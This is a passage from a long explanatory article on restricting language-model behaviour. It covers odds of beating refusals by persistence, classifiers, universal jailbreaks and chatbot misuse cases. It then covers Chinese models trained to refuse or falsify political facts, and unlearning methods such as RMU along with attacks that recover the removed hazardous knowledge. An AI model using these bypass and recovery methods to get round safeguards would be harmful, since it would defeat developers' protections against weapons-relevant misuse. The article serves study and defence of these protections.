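With p at 1% and d at 5%, this chance is about 17%. Doubling the detection rate to 10% lowers it to about 9%. A ban also works only as well as the provider can recognise a returning user. Someone who opens 25 accounts and makes 20 attempts on each has made 500 attempts, which brings the chance back to 99.3%. If a shop lets people chat without signing in, a ban may delay the user by no more than a few seconds. Requiring a payment card or proof of identity makes each new account harder to open.

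The weakest assumption here is that attempts are independent. Suppose a test finds that 1% of forbidden questions get an answer. That could mean every question has a 1% chance on each attempt, or that one question in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. In the second case, a user who keeps asking the same question has a 1% chance of success however long they persist. Most benchmarks, including this one, report only the average, which doesn't distinguish the two cases. Real models fall somewhere between them, because the sampling of each reply is partly random and because rewording a question can change its chance of getting an answer.

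Persistence can also help users more than the formula implies, since people learn from what they see. Lei and colleagues found that a first success made later ones much easier within the same conversation. As a human resources assistant, Llama-3.3 normally refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions. After it had answered one disguised question, it refused only 53.0% of plain ones, and its refusal rate for further disguised questions fell from 68.9% to 2.8%. Mistral's model still refused over 99% of plain questions after answering a disguised one, but its refusal rate for disguised questions fell from 92.9% to 29.2%. All five models in this test refused fewer disguised questions after the first success. A provider can reduce the effect by ending the conversation early, which inconveniences honest customers little.

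### Checks outside the model

Ian Jacobs, an analyst at Opus Research quoted by CX Foundation, advises companies: "Enforce scope at the product level, not just in the prompt." In practice that often means adding a classifier, a separate program that reads the user's message, the model's reply or both, and blocks whatever falls outside the job. The user's words can still fool the classifier, but it has only one task, and the user has to get past two systems that fail for different reasons. If the model lets through 1% of attempts, the classifier misses 5% of those, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, each attempt has a 0.05% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is about 22%. The true figure is probably higher, because wording that confuses one language model often confuses another.

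The best-documented classifiers are the pair that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained, in *Constitutional Classifiers*, to stop Anthropic's Claude from helping with chemical and biological weapons. In automated tests, they cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also added about 24% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version. Over about a week, 339 people held more than 300,000 chats with it, and four of them got through all eight levels of the challenge, which showed that the restricted knowledge could still be extracted.

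Classifiers have to be switched on and set up properly to work. In the Gap case, someone had been attacking the chatbots of more than a dozen of Sierra's clients. Sierra says its abuse detection caught every attempt except the one on Gap, where the protections had been "inadvertently misconfigured", according to EMARKETER's *Gap's AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns*. The company corrected the settings and left the chatbot running. An advantage of restrictions outside the model is that they can be fixed quickly, without retraining. Chipotle's fix in March didn't require retraining either.

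Most customers only ask about things like deliveries and never test a chatbot's restrictions, so restricting it may be enough for a shop. If a few people use it to get free Python code, the shop loses some computing time and is perhaps mocked for a day. Joseph DeMarco, a lawyer who specialises in cybercrime, told Gizmodo that using a company's chatbot off-topic was "somewhat analogous to taking too many free samples" at a supermarket. But the average customer's behaviour is a poor guide to the risk when one person's success can spread. The developer who connected Chipotle's chatbot to a coding tool published the project and encouraged others to do the same with other companies' chatbots. Those who copied him did not need his skill or have to repeat his failed attempts.

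The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures how much work skilled attackers need to do to defeat a model's safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said its experts had found a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a whole class of forbidden requests, in every system they had tested. The effort required had risen sharply in the areas developers guard most closely. For questions about biological misuse, the experts needed about 10 minutes to defeat one model's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat those of another model released six months later. Safeguards were much weaker for some other kinds of request, and their strength varied between developers.

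A restriction that takes an expert seven hours to bypass would be enough to protect a souvenir shop's chatbot, because nobody will spend a working day to avoid paying for a coding assistant. But seven hours is a small part of the time that a serious attempt to make a weapon would take. A universal method of bypassing the restriction also works for many questions, so the work per answer falls with each further question until the developer notices the method and blocks it.

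## Chinese models trained to withhold political facts

A developer that releases a model's weights can train the model to withhold facts about a subject. It can't rely on a system prompt to do this, because users can leave the prompt out. The best-studied examples are Chinese models that refuse, deflect or give false answers when asked about politically sensitive events, such as the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989.

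China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image, as Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). Services that can shape public opinion must pass a security assessment before release. One early set of requirements, translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, includes a bank of questions to check that a model refuses to answer them.

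### Teaching a model to refuse or deny

Suppose a model has learned in pretraining that the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Peace Prize. In post-training, the developer shows it questions about him, each paired with a refusal. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but added up over the reply:

loss = −Σ ln p(reply token | question, reply so far)

Lowering this loss makes the refusal more likely after such questions and the truthful reply less likely, because the probabilities of all replies must add up to 1. But the loss doesn't cover the same fact in other settings, such as a list of Nobel laureates.

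A developer can teach deflections and falsehoods the same way, or reward the model when a checking program accepts its answer. With rewards, nobody has to write the falsehood, because the model may come up with one the checker accepts.

Outside researchers usually have to infer this training from its results. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for signs of censorship in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 by comparing it with a publicly available model they assumed was uncensored. They fine-tuned the public model until its internal activity resembled Qwen2.5's on ordinary prompts, then ranked 518 groups of new prompts by how much the two models still differed. Prompts on subjects sensitive in China ranked well above chance. The ranking scored 0.54, where a random order scores 0.16 and a perfect one scores 1, though a second way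 of measuring the difference gave only 0.30. The result suggests that Qwen2.5 processes these subjects differently from the public model, but it rests on only two relevant groups and doesn't show which stage of training caused the difference.

### Refusals and false answers

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually asking each question in 100 separate conversations. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while the American models refused at most 2.8% of the time. About 22% of answers from DeepSeek, the newest of the Chinese models, were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the American models. One Chinese model called Liu Xiaobo "a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology".

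A model might give that answer because its developer trained it to, or because it had read too little about him. If gaps in Chinese-language text were the main cause, the Chinese models should have done much better in English. They refused less often in English, but the difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The two groups were also much closer on 30 less sensitive questions. Pan and Xu conclude that gaps in the data may explain part of the difference, but not all of it.

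Counting refusals can miss most of the censorship. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) asked nine open models 16 pointed questions in Chinese. Qwen2.5-7B refused 6% of them, Qwen3-8B refused 25%, and two newer Qwen3.5 models refused none. An automated judge also rated how closely the answers followed the Communist Party's account, from 1 to 5 (closest), and these three generations averaged 4.33, 4.83 and 5.00. The scores are rough and the questions few, but an audit that looked only for refusals would have rated the newest models the most open. Other Chinese models behaved differently; Zhipu's GLM-4, for example, averaged 1.08 when it answered.

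### Ninety questions on twelve subjects

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests whether such models still have the facts. The researchers had a language model write 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, including Tiananmen, Tibet, COVID and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and the researchers scored a false answer 0, a refusal 50 and a correct answer 100. They kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, ten for tuning their methods and 90 for the test. This selection favoured questions the model answered falsely over ones it refused to answer.

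To grade the answers, the researchers compiled reference facts using GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored OpenAI model. They extracted factual claims from 20 of its answers to each question and had another model check the claims. This gave more than 1,500 reference facts, about 17 per question. For a question about Liu Xiaobo's detention in 2008, one fact was that he had helped draft Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic reform. An automated judge identified complete refusals, gave each answer an honesty score from 0 to 100, and marked each reference fact as mentioned, absent or contradicted.

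The researchers tried changing the prompt, changing how they sampled text, and fine-tuning the models. The table shows the effect of one prompt change they tested on all five censored models.

| Model | Facts mentioned, normally | Facts mentioned, changed prompt | Answers with falsehoods, normally | Answers with falsehoods, changed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 44.9% | 72.3% | 36.6% | 20.7% |
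| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.1% | 33.7% | 45.4% | 48.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.8% | 74.4% | 37.6% | 13.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 24.5% | 61.8% | 43.9% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 25.4% | 45.2% | 43.8% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (uncensored) | 82.0% | – | 3.9% | – |

The smaller Qwen3 model mentioned more facts but gave no fewer false answers. Fine-tuning it on general examples of honest behaviour worked better, raising the share of facts it mentioned to 52.3% and lowering its false answers to 37.0%. Instructing Qwen3-32B to be honest barely reduced its false answers, from 36.6% to 35.2%.

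No technique eliminated the false answers. A change in sampling gave Qwen3-32B its lowest rate, 16.9%, and reduced DeepSeek-R1's rate to 5.6%. The DeepSeek-R1 figure is close to the uncensored model's rate, so some of the remaining false answers may have been ordinary errors.

None of the techniques gave the models information about the censored subjects, so, apart from any lucky guesses, the recovered facts must have been in the weights.

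### Models that can judge their own false answers

Even without any special technique, Qwen3-32B got 69% of the reference facts right across ten answers to each question. DeepSeek-R1 got only 26%, but the changed prompt raised this to 92%.

The researchers then showed the two Qwen3 models their own earlier answers, presented as another model's work, and asked whether they were accurate. They measured the results by balanced accuracy:

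balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of false answers flagged + share of true answers passed)

Qwen3-32B flagged 80.9% of its false answers and passed 91.7% of its true ones, for an average score of 86.3%. Random guessing would score 50%. GPT-4.1 mini scored 91.8% on the same answers. The smaller model scored 83.2%, compared with 96.3% for GPT-4.1 mini.

The framing of the question mattered a great deal. When the researchers asked the smaller model directly whether its last response had been inaccurate, it labeled only 20.5% of its false answers as inaccurate, compared with 51.6% of its true ones. These confessions would have misled an auditor who relied on them.

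Some of the larger models produced lists of other questions that a censored Chinese model would answer falsely. Such evidence is weaker than the recovered facts, because a model could recognise an official-sounding denial without knowing what really happened.

Self-judgement would also help a determined user, who can keep trying after a refusal until an answer appears but has to work out which answer to believe when several confident ones disagree. If true and false answers were equally common, about 83% of those that Qwen3-32B judged true would be true. That is a useful filter for a user with no other source, and it requires one more question per answer.

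### Withheld, missing or guessed

The study can't show that every censored fact is in the weights. The researchers looked for questions that the models sometimes answered correctly, and they asked for the best-known aspects of each subject, so obscure facts and questions that always drew a refusal were less likely to be included. Even with the changed prompt, Qwen3-32B contradicted 8.3% of the reference facts across ten answers and never mentioned another 5.9%. Some of these facts may be missing from its weights.

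Chinese developers also have reason to censor their models' training data. A draft national standard, which CSET translated as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, covers content that criticises Communist Party rule. China issued the final version in April 2025. Even without such a rule, the available text can slant a model. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that GPT-4o and Claude Opus, both American models, gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English.

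One way to look for missing facts is to test a model from before post-training. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (Sanchez, 2026) compared the probabilities that Qwen3-8B-Base gave to true statements and to false alternatives. The true statement was more probable in 14 of 31 cases. This was so for eight of the nine neutrally worded statements, but for only one of the five most provocative.

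Sanchez reads this as suppression of knowledge the model has, but the provocative statements weren't rewordings of the neutral ones. For example, the neutral statement about Tiananmen says that the government sent in the army, while the provocative one says that China censors discussion of the massacre. The model may know the first fact better than the second, or the length and style of the sentences may have affected the result. Either way, the preference was there before ordinary post-training, so that training can't have caused it.

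A lucky guess is easier to rule out. Suppose a model doesn't know the year in which a dissident left China, and guesses it correctly 5% of the time. The chance of at least three correct answers in ten attempts is then about 1%. Three correct answers would therefore be good evidence that the model knows a single fact, but the same test would produce about 17 false positives among 1,500 facts it was guessing in this way. Repeated answers also aren't independent, since a model that favours one plausible year will keep giving it. Luck is a much less likely explanation when correct answers agree on several details that nobody supplied.

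The clearest sign that a model is withholding a fact is that it states the fact in one setting and refuses to in another. Frank found that GLM-Z1, another Zhipu model, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen, but refused to discuss Tiananmen in Chinese. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes does something similar within a single reply. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the model's written reasoning and final answer differed most on politically sensitive prompts, although the model blocked only 12 of 646 sensitive topics outright.

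A fact that never appears is harder to classify. *Inside-Out* (2025) measures knowledge by pairing correct answers with wrong ones and counting how often the model ranks the correct one higher:

K = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs

In three ordinary open models, knowledge measured from internal activity exceeded what the outputs expressed by 40% on average. Some correct answers never appeared in 1,000 attempts, even though the model ranked them above every wrong answer. A model may therefore still contain a fact that researchers fail to extract. Because this gap exists in ordinary models, extracting a fact also doesn't prove that anyone trained the model to hide it.

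Measurements of a model's internal activity need their own controls. Frank trained a simple classifier on this activity to separate politically sensitive questions from others, and it was right every time. But it also succeeded when the labels were random, because there were only 48 questions and thousands of measurements for each. With the correct labels, it still did well on subjects left out of its training, so the models recognise politically sensitive questions. However, a model can recognise that a subject is sensitive without knowing the facts about it.

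Researchers can test methods for finding hidden knowledge on models they have trained to hide something. They know the knowledge is there, so a method that finds nothing has failed. For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender.

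A stronger test for real censored models would adapt Deeb and Roger's experiment on unlearning. A researcher would fine-tune a model to answer some censored questions truthfully, then test it on unrelated censored questions. If it answered those truthfully too, it must have learned the facts before the fine-tuning. If it didn't, the researcher would still need to compare it with a model that had never read about those events, and nobody has published one for these systems.

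### A thin wrapper over what the model learned

An older line of research helps explain why such small changes recover so much. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied small networks whose abilities they knew exactly. In one experiment, a network could count how often one letter appeared in a string, and they fine-tuned it to count another. In some of the training data, the second count always exceeded the first by a fixed amount q, which allowed a shortcut:

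new answer = old count + q

A network that uses the shortcut still counts the first letter and changes the result at the end, although it appears to have lost the old skill and learned a new one. Jain and colleagues call this final change a "wrapper". They found that fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying ability, and that removing a few weights or training the network a little further could bring the old behaviour back. They found similar results in language models trained on the TinyStories corpus.

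The idea that fine-tuning adds a wrapper around what a model has already learned fits one of the more surprising results from Qwen3, in which fine-tuning on ordinary chat examples made the censored models more truthful. But Jain and colleagues mostly studied toy tasks, and only fine-tuning that made small changes to the weights, so their results don't show that every kind of post-training leaves everything the model learned earlier intact.

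Later work on larger models supports part of the finding. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) located where models with 7 or 8 billion parameters processed simple facts, such as which country a city is in. In Llama 3.1 8B, the locations before and after post-training had correlations of 0.98 or higher. However, post-training changed the internal pattern linked to refusal and created new ways of representing facts. The study did not test facts that a developer had tried to suppress.

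Retraining can also hide a model's censorship without removing it. Perplexity, an AI search company, retrained a DeepSeek model to answer censored questions. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that the full-precision version refused none of ten groups of sensitive topics, but a version compressed to 8 bits per weight refused all ten. Rounding the weights had apparently undone the retraining. Perplexity was running the compressed version in its commercial service.

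In at least one model, the censorship may be hard to separate from the knowledge it hides. Frank removed the internal signal that distinguished politically sensitive questions from others. In three models this caused no mix-ups between historical events, though accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32. Qwen3-8B stopped refusing but almost never answered correctly, and 39% of its answers described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. Frank concludes that this model's knowledge of the events is entangled with the signal that triggers censorship. But the intervention also made 19% of the answers incoherent, so it may simply have damaged the model.

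## Deleting hazardous knowledge from a trained model

A developer that trains a model to deny the killings in Beijing can leave the facts in the weights, as long as most users never see them. But a single user who recovers knowledge that could help someone make a weapon can do great harm, so unlearning methods try to delete the knowledge itself. Two formal standards define how completely they must delete it, and nobody has proved that the usual methods for large models meet either.

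### Exact and approximate unlearning

Let D be the training data, F the part the developer wants the model to forget, and D∖F the data that remain. Let A be the training procedure. Training starts from random weights and reads documents in a random order, so A(D) is a probability distribution over possible models. An unlearning procedure U is *exact* if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ S] = Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ S]

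The left side is the probability of getting a model in S by training on everything and then unlearning F, and the right side is the probability of getting one by training without F from the start. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) expresses the same idea in words, saying that no observer should be able to distinguish the released model from one trained from scratch on the remaining data. Because the equation covers the model's weights as well as its answers, a method that satisfies it also meets the strict standard for removal, which still applies after further training.

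*Approximate* unlearning tolerates a small difference:

Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality must also hold with the two probabilities swapped. ε limits how far apart the distributions can be, and δ is a small allowance for rare failures. If δ is zero and an observer initially thinks a model is equally likely to come from unlearning or retraining, inspecting the weights can raise the observer's confidence in either to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 52.5% if ε is 0.1 and 73% if ε is 1.

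*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) describes a way to check such a guarantee. The researcher randomly chooses which batches of data go into the forget set, trains a model, unlearns those batches, and has an auditor guess from the resulting model which ones they were. An auditor with no information gets half the guesses right. A score reliably above half shows that ε must be larger than some minimum. But each repetition of the test needs another training run, which rules the method out for large models.

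Papers on language models usually pursue a looser goal. Ren and colleagues write it as

p_u = argmin D(p, p*)

where p* is the distribution of answers from a model retrained without the forget set, D is some measure of distance (not the dataset above), and p_u is the closest distribution the method can reach. This formula compares answers and ignores weights, so a model could satisfy it while still containing everything it was supposed to forget.

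Retraining from scratch satisfies the exact definition, but the developer would have to pay for another pretraining run and find every document that teaches the subject among trillions of words. A developer who could find those documents could have left them out of the first training run.

Even exact unlearning can leave a model with the knowledge, because the remaining documents may supply it. This result may satisfy a newspaper that wants its articles withdrawn, but not a developer who wants to remove a whole subject. For hazardous knowledge, the forget set is therefore only a sample of texts on the subject, and the method has to generalise from it to everything else the model knows about the subject.

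### A test made of near misses

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry to measure a model's hazardous knowledge. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The researchers wanted to avoid publishing hazardous knowledge, so the questions cover material that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop. At least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and lawyers reviewed the set against US export controls.

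Each question has four options, so random guessing should score about 25%. A low score suggests that a model lacks the background for the dangerous material. Building a weapon takes a long series of correct steps, so a high score doesn't prove that a model could help someone do it.

The team withheld 122 biology questions that it considered too sensitive to publish. A model's score on these was close to its score on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, which is some evidence that the public questions are a fair proxy for the withheld ones. The benchmark has since become the usual test for this kind of unlearning, and *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) calls it a "specialized standard".

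### How RMU changes a model

Li and colleagues also introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). As a network processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called its activation, which the next layer takes as input. RMU scrambles the activations at one layer when the text is about a hazardous subject and leaves them alone otherwise.

The training program keeps a frozen copy of the original model. It also picks a random direction u, a list of numbers with a total length of 1, and keeps it fixed throughout. The loss has two parts:

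forget loss = average over hazardous tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over ordinary tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Here h(t) is the activation for token t in the model being changed, h₀(t) is the activation for the same token in the frozen copy, and the squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences. The constant c sets the size of the random target, and α sets how strongly the program protects ordinary knowledge.

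As a simplified example, suppose an activation has two numbers instead of several thousand. The target c·u is (3.6, 4.8), and a token from a virology paper produces (1, 2). The forget loss is (1 − 3.6)² + (2 − 4.8)² = 14.6. The model is still identical to its frozen copy, so the retain loss is zero and the first update depends only on the forget loss. The update changes weights in the chosen layer and the two before it, which moves the activation towards the target, say to (1.52, 2.56), and reduces the forget loss to about 9.3.

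The same weights also process ordinary text. On an encyclopedia article, the update might shift an activation from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1.2), which gives a retain loss of 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. If α is 100, this adds 5 to the total loss, so the next update is weighted towards reversing this shift while still pushing the virology token's activation towards the target. Over many updates, the weights come to scramble the activations for hazardous text and barely affect those for ordinary text. The later layers then receive nearly the same large, meaningless signal for any hazardous question, and the model tends to answer with gibberish.

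The team built the biology forget set from the research papers that the test questions were based on, and the cybersecurity forget set from documents on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The team did not use the test questions themselves for unlearning. The table shows accuracy before and after RMU for three open models. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge.

| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | General knowledge |
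|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Three older methods, tested on Zephyr-7B, removed less hazardous knowledge than RMU and did more damage. RMU reduced general knowledge only slightly on average, but the losses were larger close to the forget domain. Scores fell sharply on MMLU's questions about virology and computer security, which cover introductory material that nurses and network administrators need. The team had used Wikipedia articles as the retain set, so the loss function did not distinguish ordinary virology from hazardous virology. The researchers didn't try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage.

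Unlearning can also damage a model's knowledge of subjects that seem unrelated to the one being removed. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that when two people, brands or other entities have overlapping representations inside a model, unlearning one can make the model wrong about the other. A developer who tests the model only on the forgotten subject and a general exam could easily miss these errors.

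### What was under the noise

Li and colleagues tested whether RMU had merely hidden the knowledge. They trained simple classifiers to read the right answer from the model's activations, but the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would extract the answers to two questions. The search succeeded in fewer than 50 steps on the original Yi-34B, but had produced only gibberish on the unlearned model after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours of computing.

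These results are weaker than they look, because a classifier that reads activations can find only what reaches the activations, and RMU scrambles those. The facts could still be in the weights. The researchers suspected that a method that changes only three layers might obscure knowledge more than remove it. They left fine-tuning out of the attacks they aimed to resist, reasoning that a company selling access to a model can apply unlearning after a customer fine-tunes it and before it answers anyone. That defence is not available for open-weight models.

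A few months later, the informal research note *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* examined the internals of the unlearned Zephyr-7B. When the researchers stopped the model from adding the meaningless signal, it wrote coherently about hazardous subjects again. It also regained about 71% of the biology score it had lost and 45% of the cybersecurity score, without any training on the missing facts. The remaining knowledge might have been removed, or recovering it might have required a different repair. The note suggests that RMU had repurposed some of the neurons that used to handle these subjects to produce noise, but a preliminary check was inconclusive.

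Doshi and Stickland (2024) reached similar conclusions in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* without examining the model's internals. They found that rewording questions or adding a few examples could raise an unlearned model's accuracy more than tenfold, and that training on unrelated data restored almost all of its original performance. Part of the tenfold rise may come from getting the model to answer in the right form. On a four-option test, accuracy can rise that much only if it starts below 10%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, and a model that scores so low is probably failing to name any option at all.

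### Recovering facts without teaching them

Fine-tuning is a more powerful test of removal, but it can teach a model the facts it is supposed to recover. The number of steps it takes doesn't show whether the facts were removed unless there is a reference model for comparison. Some removal methods also make fine-tuning slower in general, which would look like successful removal.

Deeb and Roger avoided the problem by asking only about held-out facts, and they based their test on a definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question nobody could guess, such as whether a lighthouse opened in 1874 or 1875, let θ be the trained weights and let U(θ) be the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the fact if

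I(U(θ); Y) = 0

meaning that the weights carry no information about the answer. If the lighthouse had opened a year later, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so the researchers estimated it by retraining each model on 628 facts, such as the years of major twentieth-century events, and measuring its accuracy on 157 others. Retraining on some facts can't restore others that are gone from the weights. But if unlearning only trained the model to answer badly across the whole subject, retraining on some of the facts may undo that for all of them.

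The held-out facts had to be independent, and WMDP's questions weren't. Some of them tested the same piece of information and others tested a skill, so Deeb and Roger had to filter the benchmark first. They scored each method by its recovery rate:

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining / original model's accuracy after the same retraining

Their figure of at least 88% for facts learned in pretraining uses this measure, which slightly overstates recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 65%, a model that knew nothing would get a recovery rate of 38% by guessing. A rate of 88% would then mean that the unlearned model had recovered about 80% of the original's advantage over guessing.

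Retraining still recovered most of the held-out facts even when RMU was made so strong that accuracy on the material it was meant to keep fell to 25%. The test also worked on a model that certainly contained the facts. Deeb and Roger trained invented birthdays into the first half of a network's layers, then ran unlearning on only the second half, so the first half kept what it had learned. The unlearning was meant to hide some birthdays and keep others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the other hidden birthdays to 83%.

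A positive result from this test is strong evidence that facts stayed in the weights. A negative result is weaker evidence that they were removed, because a method could hide each fact in a different way, and then undoing this for 628 of them would not bring back the other 157. The test also can't be used on skills such as programming, because practising some programming tasks teaches a model to do others.

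### Eight methods under simple prompting

Most users can't retrain a model, so it also matters how unlearned models respond to ordinary questions in unusual forms. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested eight methods on WMDP's biology questions. The original Zephyr-7B scored 66.5%. Unlearning with either RMU or a method called ELM lowered this to around 30%, so the two looked equally effective on the benchmark. But one simple change to the prompt raised ELM's score to 57.3%, recovering about three quarters of what it had lost. No prompt change had a comparable effect on the other seven methods.

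However, four of those seven methods also lowered the models' scores on general knowledge, so some of their apparent resistance may come from general damage to the models. RMU and two other methods resisted the prompts and kept general ability roughly intact.

Jang's team also found that only 40% of RMU's replies named one of the four options, and about 40% of those were correct. The team scored every other reply at 25%, the rate expected from guessing. The weighted average is 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25% = 31%, so the overall score near chance combined some remaining knowledge with a lot of gibberish. The team concludes that the format of the answers better explains many earlier reports of recovered knowledge.

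They also overstate RMU's effect by describing it as robust removal. Deeb and Roger had already recovered most of the facts from RMU models by fine-tuning. RMU seems to offer real protection against someone who can only chat with the model, but very little against someone who has its weights.

### Audits that find what was never there

An audit can also make the opposite mistake, concluding that the model has knowledge it doesn't have. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that both fine-tuning and prompt-based attacks can add new information to the model being tested.

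Even a much cruder audit can produce a false alarm. Suppose an auditor asks each four-option question in 20 different wordings and counts the knowledge as recovered if any of the 20 answers is right. A model that guesses at random, independently each time, will pass on 1 − 0.75²⁰ = 99.7% of the questions. But a user who wanted the information couldn't pick out the lucky guesses as the auditor did, because they wouldn't have the answer key.

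A milder version of this affects careful studies too. Deeb and Roger tried several training settings and reported the most successful, which may partly explain why their control model scored slightly above chance even though it had never seen the invented birthdays.

Generalisation can also cause false alarms. Some audits test whether a text was in the training data by measuring how well the model predicts it. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) points out that a model can predict a text well without having seen it, because the text resembles others, an effect the paper calls "false memory". To avoid this, the paper proposes planting examples that no model could predict without having trained on them, such as an enthusiastic film review labelled "negative". If the auditor can still detect these after unlearning, the model must have kept something from them.

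A score above 25% on WMDP doesn't by itself prove that unlearning failed, because a model may work out some of the answers from general biology.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* recommends that audits add as little information as possible. This would keep audits from wrongly concluding that a model retains knowledge it has lost, but taken strictly it would also rule out fine-tuning, the test that has exposed the most hidden knowledge. A better solution is to run the same audit on facts the model certainly doesn't know. Yang and Yeung included 16 invented facts that none of their models had seen. If an audit "recovers" those as readily as the unlearned facts, the audit itself is producing the answers rather than revealing what the model retained.

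### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

A model can give the same answers as one that never saw the data and still contain what it learned. Lee, Foote and colleagues showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), using small models of 100 million parameters. They trained one model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a reference model on the English alone. Korean was the knowledge to be removed. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference model's predictions on both languages until the two models' predictions were almost indistinguishable, a closer match than any practical unlearning method can be expected to achieve.

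Next they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps. The bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the reference model did. Its answers had matched the reference model's, but its weights still held something that made Korean easy to recover.

The researchers had also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the same predictions. It relearned Korean about as slowly as the reference model. They repeated the experiment with arithmetic, using multiplication and division as the forget domain and addition and subtraction as the retain domain, and found the same pattern.

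That suggested a remedy that doesn't need a reference model. The developer applies an ordinary unlearning method, then trains a new model from random weights to imitate the unlearned one, a process called distillation. The new model may be trained on documents about the forgotten subject, but it learns to match the unlearned model's predictions of the next word rather than the actual next word. By the data processing inequality, it can learn no more about a hidden fact than those predictions reveal, so facts that remain in the old model but no longer show up in its predictions can't reach the new one.

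In Lee's experiments, distillation made all three unlearning methods much harder to reverse, and in some cases the distilled model relearned almost as slowly as the reference model. Distillation worked less well after RMU on the arithmetic task, where RMU had left the first model with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division and only 62% on addition and subtraction. The best alternative had left 1.3% and 80%. A distilled model inherits both the knowledge that unlearning failed to remove from its teacher and the damage it did to other skills. It might even inherit a fact that the teacher suppresses too strongly. For example, if the teacher gives 1874 a much lower probability than 1873 or 1875, the gap reveals the year.

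Training a new model from random weights is expensive, so Lee's team also tried damaging the old one and repairing it:

new starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

If α is 0, the weights don't change, and as α approaches 1, almost nothing is left of the old weights. (This α is unrelated to the one in RMU.) Distillation then restores the general abilities. More damage makes the forgotten subject harder to recover but takes more compute to repair. At the method's strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and producing it took 60–80% of the compute. The developer had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data as belonging to one domain or the other.

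Those figures come from small models with cleanly separated subjects, such as Korean and English, which share far less than hazardous and ordinary virology do. Lee and colleagues report that the method also made unlearning more robust on WMDP, which is closer to the real problem. For a developer that already plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one, the extra cost would be fairly small. For anyone else, the method is still very expensive, even at 20–40% less than the cost of retraining.

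### Changes that are harder to reverse

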